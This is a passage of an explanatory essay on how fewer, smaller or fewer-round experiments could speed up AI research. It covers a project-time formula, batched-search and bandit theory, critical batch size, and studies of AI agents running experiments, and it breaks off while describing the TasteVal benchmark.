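# Fewer Experiments, Smaller Experiments or Fewer Rounds: Three Ways Better Researchers Could Speed Up AI Research

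## The three savings and how they combine

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their abilities from data instead of following rules written by hand. Developers choose a design for a model, usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a training process adjusts those numbers until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Researchers look for better designs, training methods and data, mostly by experiment. They change something, train a model with the change, and compare its results with those of a model without the change.

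Experiments take anywhere from minutes to weeks and use specialised chips called GPUs, which are expensive and in short supply. A better researcher, whether a person or an AI system, could save in three ways: by getting the answer from fewer experiments, by using less computing power in each, or by needing fewer rounds of experiments, where each round has to wait for the results of the one before. These savings shouldn't be combined into a single figure for how good the researcher is, because they relieve different constraints, and a saving on the wrong constraint can leave a project as slow as before.

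### Why AI research needs experiments

Theory mostly can't predict which changes will help, so researchers need many experiments. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the AI company Hugging Face's account of how it built a small language model called SmolLM3, gives an example. Training on a vast archive of scientific papers does not produce better models, and it can make small ones worse, even though the archive looks like ideal material for a model that should be good at mathematics and science. The team explains that such papers are highly specialised and written in a narrow academic style, far from the varied text that models learn best from. This explanation seems obvious in hindsight, but the opposite prediction seemed obvious too.

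So the team ran more than 100 ablations, which are experiments that change one thing and keep everything else the same. Ablations and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour), while the main training run, which produced the finished model, took 276,480. More than a third of the computing time therefore went on finding out what to do and fixing what went wrong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes this kind of work from engineering and describes research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. Skill at this is called research taste.

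Projects start small because small experiments use little computing power. A standard SmolLM3 ablation trained a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) on 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about a day and a half on eight GPUs. That is roughly 300 GPU-hours, or a thousandth of the main run, which trained 3 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a similar progression for a typical month at a leading AI company. Most of the computing power goes into one big training run, and a number of teams share the rest. Each team trains one small model a week and does tiny warm-up runs in between to debug its code. Ideas that work at small scale get a larger test, and the best go into the big run. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, drawing on the work of an Anthropic researcher, describes the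 purpose as reducing uncertainty before the laboratory commits the computing power.

The steps also build on one another. Hugging Face advises testing a promising change against the current baseline, adding it to the baseline if it works, and testing the next change against the new baseline. A team that follows this advice cannot launch all its experiments at once, because later baselines depend on earlier results.

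### Plentiful researchers, scarce compute

Computing power, or compute, is expensive. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That covers every use, including final training and serving customers. Experiment compute is the part a laboratory sets aside for research runs, and other uses compete for the same chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

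Researchers used to be scarce as well. That changes if AI systems can do the research, because a company can start thousands of copies of an AI researcher much sooner than it can build and fill another data centre. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptical case that progress would not speed up in proportion, then argues against it. (A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving its own software, without more hardware.) Sceptics argue that nobody knows what works in machine learning without running experiments, which take compute. On this view, past some point, extra AI researchers would only be waiting for the same chips.

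Economists would ask whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A landowner, for example, can dig a ditch with one excavator or with many people holding spades. Inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other, like lorries and drivers. A tenth driver adds nothing to a firm with nine lorries. If one input grows without limit while the other stays fixed, output approaches a ceiling when the two are complements but keeps growing, though perhaps slowly, when they are substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is above one for substitutes and below one for complements, and the production functions in models of AI takeoff depend heavily on it.

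Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give decent arguments both for and against the idea that labour can replace compute. With more time to think, people or AI systems can design experiments more carefully, choose among them better and try things out at small scale first. But ideas eventually need a test that uses a lot of compute, and more thinking can't replace that test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, leans towards mutual dependence, because researchers need chips to sort good ideas from bad ones and the chips are of no use without researchers to direct them.

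Using data from four AI companies, Whitfill and Wu found that labour and compute looked like substitutes if they counted raw compute, but like complements if they counted near-frontier experiments. These are runs whose size is a sizeable fraction of the largest training runs of the time. The difference matters for the three savings because clever researchers can do much more with a fixed supply of chips if small runs can answer the important questions than if only large runs can.

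Recent evidence from inside a laboratory neither directly supports nor refutes the sceptic's claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding also does not directly test the sceptic's claim, which is about what happens when compute stands still, because Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year.

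### A formula for project time

Talk of "compute bottlenecks" conflates two causes of delay in a project, the quantity of work and the time spent waiting. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists them as separate obstacles to an explosion: a fixed amount of compute limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of systems could take months. The same distinction applies within a single research project, and five quantities are enough to describe it.

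- N is the experiment count, the total number of runs the project needs. A run is one execution of an experiment, usually the training of a model followed by a measurement.
- c is the compute per run, in GPU-hours.
- R is the number of rounds. A round is a batch of runs that the researchers launch together and whose results they need before they can design the next batch.
- F is the speed of the cluster, in GPU-hours supplied per hour. For a cluster that works on nothing else, this is simply the number of GPUs.
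- d is the shortest possible duration of a round, in hours.

The project needs N × c GPU-hours and the cluster supplies F per hour, so the work takes at least Nc/F hours, which is the throughput limit. The rounds must also run one after another, and each lasts at least d hours, so the work takes at least R × d hours, which is the latency limit.

Suppose now that the rounds are all equal. Each contains N/R runs and needs Nc/R GPU-hours, which the cluster can deliver in Nc/(RF) hours. The round lasts that long or d hours, whichever is longer. Multiplying by the number of rounds gives the time for the project:

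T = max(Nc/F, R × d)

Suppose a project consists of 600 runs at 1,000 GPU-hours each, in 30 rounds of 20 runs, and each round takes at least 12 hours. This run size is realistic, since the SmolLM3 ablations averaged a little over 1,000 GPU-hours. The project needs 600,000 GPU-hours. On 2,500 GPUs, the throughput limit is 240 hours and the latency limit is 360 hours, so the project takes 360 hours, or 15 days. A third of the GPU capacity is unused over that time.

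On a smaller cluster of 1,000 GPUs, the latency limit is still 360 hours, but the throughput limit rises to 600 hours, so the project takes 600 hours. The table gives the project time in hours on both clusters for the original plan and for four improvements, each of which halves something.

| Change to the plan | 2,500 GPUs | 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 600 |
| Half as many runs, same number of rounds | 360 | 360 |
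| Half as many rounds, same number of runs | 240 | 600 |
| Half the compute per run, same duration | 360 | 360 |
| Half the compute per run and half the duration | 180 | 300 |

On the large cluster, a researcher who needs 300 runs instead of 600 saves no time, because each round still takes twelve hours even with only ten runs in it. A researcher who still needs 600 runs but does them in 15 rounds of 40 saves 120 hours. On the small cluster, halving the number of runs saves 240 hours, while halving the number of rounds saves none because the chips were already busy the whole time.

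The two limits are equal at the crossover, F = Nc/(Rd), which is about 1,667 GPUs in the example. Buying more GPUs helps up to that point because the project is short of chips. Beyond it, the project is limited by waiting time, so more GPUs don't help unless the researchers also fit more useful runs into each round.

Real rounds differ in size, which makes a project take somewhat longer than the formula suggests. Suppose that 10 of the 30 rounds have 40 runs each and the other 20 have 10 each, still 600 in total. On 2,500 GPUs, a large round takes 16 hours and a small one takes the minimum of 12, so the project takes 400 hours, longer than either limit. The formula also assumes that runs divide evenly over the chips and that nothing crashes, so it is best read as a lower bound.

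### What sets the length of a round

A model learns through a long series of small updates, each starting from the numbers that the last one left behind. A sample configuration in Hugging Face's guide has 20,000 such steps. A team can spread the work of one step over more GPUs, within limits, but it must do the steps in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this serial depth. More compute lets a laboratory run more streams of experiments side by side, but speeding up a single stream takes a technological advance, such as faster chips. Trammell compares this to doubling a robot factory's productivity, which no number of engineers could do in ten minutes because they would have to find improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over.

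In the SmolLM3 project, for example, pretraining ablations occupied 192 GPUs for 15 days. A standard ablation took eight GPUs for a day and a half, so the team could run 24 at once but only ten in succession. With ten times as many GPUs, the team could have run 240 at once, but still only ten in succession unless it spread each run over more chips.

Besides the runs in a round, d includes the time someone spends reading the results, deciding what they mean, writing new code and launching the next batch. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) measures this time in twelve sessions in which an AI agent ran a loop of experiments on its own. The agent's reading, planning and editing took 25.6 of the 62.2 hours, or 41%, so the sessions could have gone at most 2.4 times as fast even if every experiment had finished instantly. These experiments were very short, and thinking would take up a far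 smaller share of the time if each run lasted days.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is a case study of a longer project, in which an AI agent worked on model design for about ten weeks. The agent submitted roughly 150 jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours, and its median run lasted about two and a half hours. Run one after another, 150 jobs of that length would take 375 hours, less than a quarter of the 1,680 hours in ten weeks. A few very long runs could account for some of the remaining time, and the agent may also have waited in queues, since it shared its cluster with other users. Still, the running time of the experiments does not seem to have been the main limit on the project's pace.

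Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI system that speeds up the coding part of research about a hundredfold. They expect research overall to speed up much less, because waiting for runs, discussing results and deciding what to do next would then take up most of the loop. Such a system would remove almost all of the coding part of d and leave the rest unchanged.

### Narrower runs and shorter runs

"Smaller experiments" can mean narrower runs or shorter ones. A narrower run uses less compute over the same number of hours, typically by occupying fewer GPUs, while a shorter run uses less compute because it ends sooner. The last two rows of the table show how this difference affects project time on 2,500 GPUs. Halving the compute of every run saves no time if the runs only become narrower, but it halves the project time if they become shorter.

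Hugging Face describes two ways to shrink an ablation, which correspond roughly to this distinction. One is to train the full-size model on less data. Some SmolLM3 ablations used the full 3 billion parameters but 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. At the same batch size, that means about a hundredth as many sequential steps, so the run is shorter. The other is to train a smaller model instead. While developing Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters with 32 billion active at a time, the Chinese company behind it ran some of its ablations on a model with 3 billion parameters and half a billion active. A small model that trains for as many steps on proportionately fewer GPUs takes about as long as the big one would. A team can use more GPUs to finish sooner, but that leaves fewer for the other runs in the round.

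Early stopping shortens individual runs but may not shorten a round. Suppose a researcher starts twenty twelve-hour runs, sees after six hours that nineteen are hopeless, and stops those. That saves nearly half the round's compute. But if the next design depends on the twentieth run's final result, the next round still has to wait the full twelve hours. To start it sooner, the researcher has to stop the promising run early too and predict its final result.

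Laboratories can also choose how to use an efficiency gain. In an example from Forethought's report on AI R&D automation, if better algorithms make training new AI systems 30 times as efficient, developers could cut training time by a factor of three and use the remaining factor of ten for a larger model. Teams running experiments have the same choice, and if a team always uses its gains for bigger runs, its rounds will never get shorter.

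### Why the savings do not multiply

Suppose one researcher is twice as good in all three respects. The project now needs 300 runs instead of 600 and 15 rounds instead of 30, and each run takes half the compute and half the time. The work goes four times as fast, not the eight times you would get by multiplying the three factors. On 2,500 GPUs, the throughput limit falls to 60 hours and the latency limit to 90, so the project takes 90 hours instead of 360. On 1,000 GPUs, the time falls from 600 hours to 150.

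This is because fewer runs and runs that use less compute both lower the throughput limit, while fewer rounds and shorter rounds both lower the latency limit. Each limit falls by a factor of four, and the project can't finish sooner than either allows. If the runs were narrower but no shorter, the same researcher would finish in 180 hours on either cluster, which is only twice as fast on the larger one.

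A popular measure of research skill is the compute multiplier, which is how many times less compute one researcher needs than another to reach the same result. It covers the product of N and c but leaves out R and d. In the example, a compute multiplier of two saves between 240 and 300 hours on the small cluster. On the large one it saves between 0 and 180 hours, depending on whether using less compute also makes the rounds shorter.

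### Many projects on one cluster

So far we have assumed that the cluster belongs to a single project, so any time its chips sit idle is wasted. But Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that in a laboratory, while one team is writing code or analysing its results, the GPUs are running another team's experiments.

If three independent projects like the one above run side by side on a cluster of 5,000 GPUs, each uses about 1,667 GPUs and all three finish after 360 hours. Running them one after another, each with the whole cluster to itself, would take 1,080 hours, because each project would still have to wait for its 30 rounds to finish. If the researchers learn to do with half as many runs, half the cluster becomes free and three more projects fit into it. The laboratory then gets six results every 15 days instead of three, although each project still takes 360 hours.

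Rounds limit how fast a laboratory can get through a chain of discoveries in which each one needs the last. If a second project cannot start until the first has finished, the two together take 720 hours, however large the cluster. The laboratory can still use its cluster fully if it has enough independent projects worth running. How much of AI research consists of such chains is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about how fast the field could go comes from different answers to it.

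A laboratory can try to speed up one important chain by giving it more of the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this does little at present. They estimate that raising the best team's share of compute from 20% to 100% would make it perhaps 1.5 times as fast, rather than five, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding, they think the speedup could approach five times. The formula gives some reason to doubt this higher figure, which holds only if the team was initially short of chips and stays below the crossover with five times as many, or if it can think of five times as many useful runs to put in each round.

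### What could stop each saving

Each saving probably has its own limit. A researcher can reduce the number of experiments only until the remaining questions are ones that must be tested, as with the archive of scientific papers that should have helped but didn't.

Researchers can reduce compute per run only so far, because some effects appear only at scale. Even after more than 100 ablations, the SmolLM3 team had to restart its main run after a trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem of this kind. The restart and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours.

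Researchers can cut rounds only where one step does not depend on the result of the step before. Even then, saving a round usually requires extra runs, because the researcher must launch some that earlier results would have ruled out.

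## What mathematics says about sequential and parallel experiments

The number of extra runs needed to save a round depends on how much a researcher can learn from each result about the options that are still untested. Mathematicians have worked out this number for several simple kinds of search. In some of them, saving a round takes almost no extra runs, while in others it takes more than any laboratory could afford.

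### Searching for a threshold

Suppose a researcher wants to find the highest learning rate at which a model still trains stably. (The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's parameters.) The threshold could be at any of 1,024 closely spaced positions, and a run at one setting shows whether the threshold is above or below it.

A researcher who tests one setting at a time starts in the middle of the scale, discards half of it, and repeats. This reduces 1,024 positions to one in ten rounds, with ten tests. Three tests per round, at the quarter points, reduce the remaining scale to a quarter each time. The search then takes five rounds but 15 tests. With 31 tests per round, it takes two rounds. The first divides the scale into 32 blocks of 32 positions, and the second finds the right position within one block. A researcher with only one round must test every boundary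 between neighbouring positions, which takes 1,023 tests.

The table adds a plan with three rounds and shows how long each plan would take on three clusters. As in the earlier example, each run uses 1,000 GPU-hours and a round takes at least 12 hours.

| Rounds | Total tests | Hours on 100 GPUs | Hours on 1,000 GPUs | Hours on 2,500 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 5 | 15 | 150 | 60 | 60 |
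| 3 | 28 | 280 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 62 | 620 | 62 | 25 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 1,023 | 409 |

The fastest plan depends on the size of the cluster. Testing one setting at a time is fastest with 100 GPUs, three rounds are fastest with 1,000, and two rounds are fastest with 2,500. Going from ten rounds to five requires only five extra tests, but going from two rounds to one requires 961.

For n positions and k rounds, this method needs about k × (n^(1/k) − 1) tests. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei, Paparas and Recker, 2020) proves that no method can beat this by more than a constant factor, even if it picks its tests at random.

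They also studied a search in which the candidates have no useful order. Suppose that one of 1,024 unrelated files in a dataset is ruining a model, and each run can check one file. A clean result rules out only that file. The search takes about 1,024 tests in one round and, on average, about 768 in two rounds, 563 in ten and 512 if the researcher checks one file at a time. Waiting for results helps only because the researcher can stop once the bad file turns up, so checking every file at once takes at most about twice as many tests, on average, as checking them one at a time.

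### Choosing among noisy options

In both searches, a single run was enough to answer each question. Machine learning experiments are usually noisier, because two runs of the same design can give different results if they start from different random numbers. Statisticians call the problem of choosing among options with noisy results a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A player must decide which of several machines to play without knowing their average payouts.

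*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) is motivated by clinical trials. Doctors have two treatments and T patients, and they treat the patients in batches because they can't wait for each patient's outcome before treating the next. They want to minimise regret, the expected total benefit that patients lose when some get the worse treatment. The proposed policy splits each batch evenly between the treatments until one is clearly better, then gives that one to all remaining patients. If neither is clearly better by the last batch, the doctors give that batch the treatment with the higher average outcome so far.

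If the difference between the treatments is the size that causes the most regret, the regret from treating T patients in M batches grows roughly as T to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). For a million patients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is 10,000 with two batches, about 2,700 with three and 1,600 with four. Doctors who saw every outcome before treating the next patient would still have a regret of about 1,000. In general, about log log T batches are enough to come close to this. For a million patients, that is between four and five batches, with base-2 logarithms.

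Doctors need more batches if they also want to do as well as possible in easy cases, where one treatment is much better. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) finds that, for any fixed number of treatments, they need about log T batches, or 20 for a million patients. It also proves nearly matching lower bounds, which hold even if the doctors choose the size of each batch based on earlier results. Beyond about log T batches, more frequent feedback improves regret only by a constant factor, according to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019).

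An AI laboratory cares less about regret than about picking the right design in the end, since a failed experiment wastes compute but harms no patient. In *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017) studied a problem closer to the laboratory's, which is how to find the k coins most likely to land heads among n biased coins, using as few tosses as possible. A coin corresponds to a proposed change to a model, and a toss to a run that either beats the baseline or doesn't.

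One natural method is to toss every coin several times, discard the worse half and repeat. Finding one winner among 65,536 coins this way takes 16 rounds. Agarwal and colleagues found that the researcher can discard an increasing share each round, because when fewer coins remain, each can have more tosses for the same total, which makes the estimates more reliable. Their method needs about log* n rounds, where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before it falls to 1. For 65,536 the sequence is 16, 4, 2, 1, so log* n is four, and it is at most five for any list that anyone could write down.

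With r rounds, the number of tosses is proportional to

(n/Δ²) × (log^(r) n + log(k/δ))

Here Δ is the gap in quality between the worst coin in the winning set and the best coin outside it, δ is the acceptable chance of error, and log^(r) n is the logarithm taken r times, but never less than 1. With 65,536 coins, one winner and a 5% chance of error, the second bracket is about 20 for one round and about 5 for four rounds. Ignoring constants, one round therefore needs roughly four times as many tosses as four rounds, whereas for the threshold, doing everything at once took a hundred times as many tests.

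The difference arises because most of the tosses are repeats that average out noise, and repeats can run at the same time. The formula also shows that halving Δ quadruples the number of tosses, so a laboratory testing a fixed list of ideas for ever smaller improvements will probably run short of chips long before it runs short of rounds.

### When parallel tests barely help

This trade-off isn't possible for some problems. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies how to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface that may have sharp creases. The surface has d dimensions, and each query returns the height and slope at one point. Gradient descent, the standard method, makes one query, takes a step downhill, and then makes another query.

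For up to about √d rounds, where d is the number of dimensions, a method that makes a huge number of queries per round can do essentially no better than gradient descent, which makes one. In a million dimensions, extra queries are almost no help for about the first thousand rounds.

The proof constructs a surface from a sequence of hidden directions, which the searcher must find to get near the bottom. In a space with so many dimensions, almost any guess is nearly at right angles to a direction the searcher doesn't know yet, so it reveals nothing about that direction. Each round uncovers only the next direction in the sequence, however many guesses it includes. Similarly, in a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, a thousand people can't find the tenth clue much sooner than one person can.

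Parallel queries do help beyond √d rounds, but the total number of queries can be far larger. In a million dimensions, with an allowed error of one in a thousand, gradient descent takes about a million queries in a million rounds. The method that Bubeck and colleagues propose needs about 10,000 rounds but 10^16 queries, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is a hundredth of the rounds but ten billion times as many queries, although a method that needs fewer queries may exist.

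The theorem shows that the worst surfaces are this hard. Typical ones may be easier, and nobody has shown that AI research resembles the worst ones. But the theorem does rule out a general argument that enough parallel experiments can always replace waiting.

### Why research needs more rounds than the theorems suggest

The bandit theorems assume that all the options are known at the start, but in research many options come out of earlier results. The theorems therefore give less support than they seem to for the hope that AI research could proceed in a handful of large rounds. The SmolLM3 team, for example, discovered a problem with its main run after a trillion tokens, and it could hardly have listed the remedy as a candidate before anyone knew of the problem.

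Suppose five rounds are enough to pick the best idea from any list, but each list depends on what the researchers learned from the one before. A project that works through twelve lists then needs 60 rounds. More chips would let the researchers test longer lists, but wouldn't let them write the twelfth list before seeing the results of the eleventh. A researcher with better foresight might be able to write it sooner, by thinking of ideas that others would have only after seeing the data.

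The other assumptions matter less, and some make research look easier than it is while others make it look harder. A coin's bias is fixed, but the value of a change to a model can depend on which other changes the team has already adopted. With 20 yes-or-no changes that all interact, there are more than a million combinations to compare. Agarwal and colleagues also assume that the researcher knows a lower limit for the gap Δ, and without one it's hard to decide how many repeats to launch. On the other hand, tossing one coin gives no information about the others, while real researchers have hunches about untested ideas and can learn about one design from the results of a similar one. They should therefore need fewer runs than the theorems require.

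### How short a single run can be

Even a project with only one round must wait for its longest run. Training steps must happen in order, so the main way to shorten a run with more GPUs is to make more progress in each step. Each step estimates the direction of improvement from a batch of training examples. A larger batch gives a better estimate, and a team can divide its examples among more GPUs.

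McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained why this stops working. The estimate from a small batch is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each step almost twice as useful. The estimate from a very large batch is already close to the true direction, so doubling it again uses twice the computation for almost nothing. The relation they derived for a model that must reach a given level of performance is

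(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps in the run, and E is the number of training examples it processes. Smin and Emin are the smallest numbers of steps and examples that could ever be enough. If a team limits the run to 1.25 times the minimum number of steps, the first bracket is 0.25, so the second must be 4, and the run processes five times the minimum number of examples. At the critical batch size, Emin/Smin, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples.

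The table uses an example model that needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens, so its critical batch size is a million tokens. It assumes that the team adds enough GPUs as the batch grows to keep each step at two seconds.

| Steps | Tokens processed | Batch size in tokens | Duration of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 12.5 billion | 250,000 | 27.8 hours |
| 20,000 | 20 billion | 1 million | 11.1 hours |
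| 12,500 | 50 billion | 4 million | 6.9 hours |
| 11,000 | 110 billion | 10 million | 6.1 hours |

This run takes at least 5.6 hours, however many GPUs it uses. Even cutting it from 11.1 hours to 6.9 takes two and a half times the compute, which means fewer runs in the same round or a longer wait for chips.

The relation fitted a range of tasks in 2018, from image recognition to the computer game Dota 2, although its derivation relied on assumptions that McCandlish and colleagues themselves called unfounded. They also proposed a shortcut for finding the critical batch size by measuring how noisy the estimates are during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this shortcut on two language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took copies of each model at various points in its training, continued training them with different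 batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch size that did not harm training. The shortcut gave values too small by several orders of magnitude.

The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. This suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them during training. With that schedule, Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model to a slightly better result than the original run in 43% fewer steps, which saves substantial time without requiring extra training data.

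Other work also finds that batches can be made larger with little loss. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained on 10.4 billion tokens and found almost no difference in the best achievable result between batches of 256,000 tokens and batches of 2 million. The larger batch needs about 5,000 steps instead of 40,000.

The largest batch a team can use efficiently seems to depend on how much data the run uses. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that this critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens, and it cites an earlier fit with an exponent of 0.47. On that fit, a run on 10 billion tokens has a critical batch of about 1.1 million tokens and takes roughly 8,700 steps, while a run on a trillion tokens has a critical batch of 10 million and takes about 100,000 steps. If both runs use their critical batch size, the smaller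 one uses a hundredth of the data but still needs about 9% of the steps, so training on less data saves much more compute than time.

The 2018 relation has also been challenged. Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of up to a billion parameters and found that the relation does not hold during the constant phase. Larger batches needed more data to reach modest targets, as McCandlish and colleagues would predict, but they needed less data, as well as fewer steps, to reach more demanding ones.

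So within some range a team can save both time and compute, which the older relation doesn't allow. The replacement formula that Zhou and colleagues fitted still has a minimum number of steps, and the data requirement still rises steeply as a run approaches it. In the newer work, a run's minimum duration is shorter than people thought.

### Trammell's argument about parallel research

Trammell doubts that a laboratory could speed up research indefinitely by adding AI researchers, both because of serial depth and because someone has to divide up the thinking. A second team that discovers the same algorithm as the first adds no new algorithm, whereas a second factory doubles the output of goods. More researchers help only if they pursue different plans, learn from one another's results, and can fit their findings together.

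He calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology". It could be an accurate simulator that lets engineers test several changes to a factory at once, or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. At any time, the pace of research depends on either the supply of researchers and other inputs or the technology for using them in parallel, whichever is scarcer. In standard growth models, which leave out the second constraint, doubling the research inputs always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

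The searches earlier in this section show how much the speedup from running more tests in each round can vary. Running 31 times as many makes the search for one bad file among unrelated ones about 31 times as fast. It makes the search for a threshold five times as fast, because that search then takes two rounds instead of ten. It makes almost no difference in the search for Bubeck and colleagues' hidden sequence. The speedup for AI research depends on which of these searches it most resembles, and that probably differs from one research question to another.

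Trammell points out that a laboratory could never get enough chips to run every possible experiment at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. Copies of an AI researcher can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects that automation could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies share the same biases, so many of them may pursue the same idea. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

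Automated research could still accelerate. If parallelization technology improves as fast as research inputs grow, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it can only sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint in the past, which would explain why we can learn little from historical data about limits on parallelization.

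To find out, he proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each population makes in a fixed period. At some size, additional agents will mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much that size changes. The fixed period matters because improvements get harder to find as a project goes on, and in a longer test researchers could mistake this for a limit on parallel work.

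### Comparisons of AI agents

A few teams have compared agents working in sequence with agents working in parallel, though none has run this experiment. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 13 long tasks, including scheduling, code-breaking and designing a small image classifier. In each task, the agent proposes a solution, gets a score and tries to improve on it. One setup used the whole budget for a single long run. Another divided it among four independent runs and kept the best result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single run averaged 0.47 and the best of four averaged 0.54.

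This is odd in theory, because a searcher who sees more results before choosing the next test can always ignore them, so more feedback should never hurt. But the agents didn't make the best use of their feedback. They tended to settle on one kind of solution early and spend the rest of the budget refining it, and eight runs on the same problem ended with scores from 68 to 100.

A third arrangement did much better, scoring 0.78. It alternated between four parallel attempts and one long one, and each new set of attempts started from the best work so far but with an empty conversation history. By the budget shares that Cai and colleagues give, its longest chain of work was about 46% as long as the single run. But part of the gain came from clearing the history, which on its own raised the single run's average from 0.45 to 0.55 in a comparison on 11 of the tasks. The budget also limited only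 the text that the agents read and wrote, not the computing time of their experiments or the number of solutions they could submit. On the code-breaking task, the single long run still did best.

*CHART* (2026) comes closer to changing only the number of rounds. It trained two versions of the same model to answer questions by searching for information, with a budget of about 25 searches each. One made a single search per turn and the other about four. The parallel version used 4.4 times fewer turns and was 4 percentage points more accurate. But each version was trained only once. The searches were also for existing information, where a query often doesn't depend on the answer to the last one.

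SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud GPUs, ran a test with actual training experiments. An agent repeatedly edited a training script, ran it for five minutes, and kept the changes that helped. With 16 GPUs it reached a given result in about 8 hours, while a simulated agent with one GPU took about 72. The parallel agent was nine times as fast but used about 128 GPU-hours, 1.8 times as many as the sequential agent. The direction fits the theory that fewer rounds require more runs, but the comparison doesn't hold compute equal and the slower agent was only simulated.

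Prime Intellect compared AI models on the kind of task Trammell has in mind, a race to train NanoGPT faster, at equal hours, equal numbers of experiments and equal amounts of text written. The models ranked almost the same at equal hours as at equal numbers of experiments. But Prime Intellect compared different models, not different numbers of agents, so its results can't show what parallel work adds. The results also varied a lot between attempts.

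None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of rounds. A test that did would have to give the same agent the same number of runs, the same run size and the same limit on thinking, and change only how many runs the agent must launch before it sees the results.

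## Tests of whether AI can choose or predict experiments well enough to run fewer

Good judgement about untested ideas can reduce the experiment count in two ways.

One way to run fewer experiments is to choose more informative ones. In the earlier example, one file among 1,024 is ruining a model, and checking files one at a time takes about 512 runs on average. A researcher who thinks of training on half the files can tell from the result which half contains the bad one, and repeating this finds it in ten runs.

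The other way to run fewer experiments is to predict a result well enough that the run is unnecessary. If a researcher has 20 ideas and can tell that 12 of them will fail, only eight need a run. Wrongly rejecting a good idea can be a much worse mistake than testing a bad one, which wastes only one run. The researcher loses everything the good idea would have gained, and nobody finds out because nobody ran the experiment.

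Choosing experiments and predicting their results are overlapping skills, since an experiment teaches little if the researcher can already predict its result. Several groups tested these skills in 2026, some by giving AI models a whole project to direct and others by asking only for predictions.

### How TasteVal works

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments and learn from them when given a problem to solve. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and making models resist adversarial prompts. The tasks are secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but the paper describes a similar task that isn't in the benchmark. In that task, the researcher must pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection,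 and the score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text in all nine languages.

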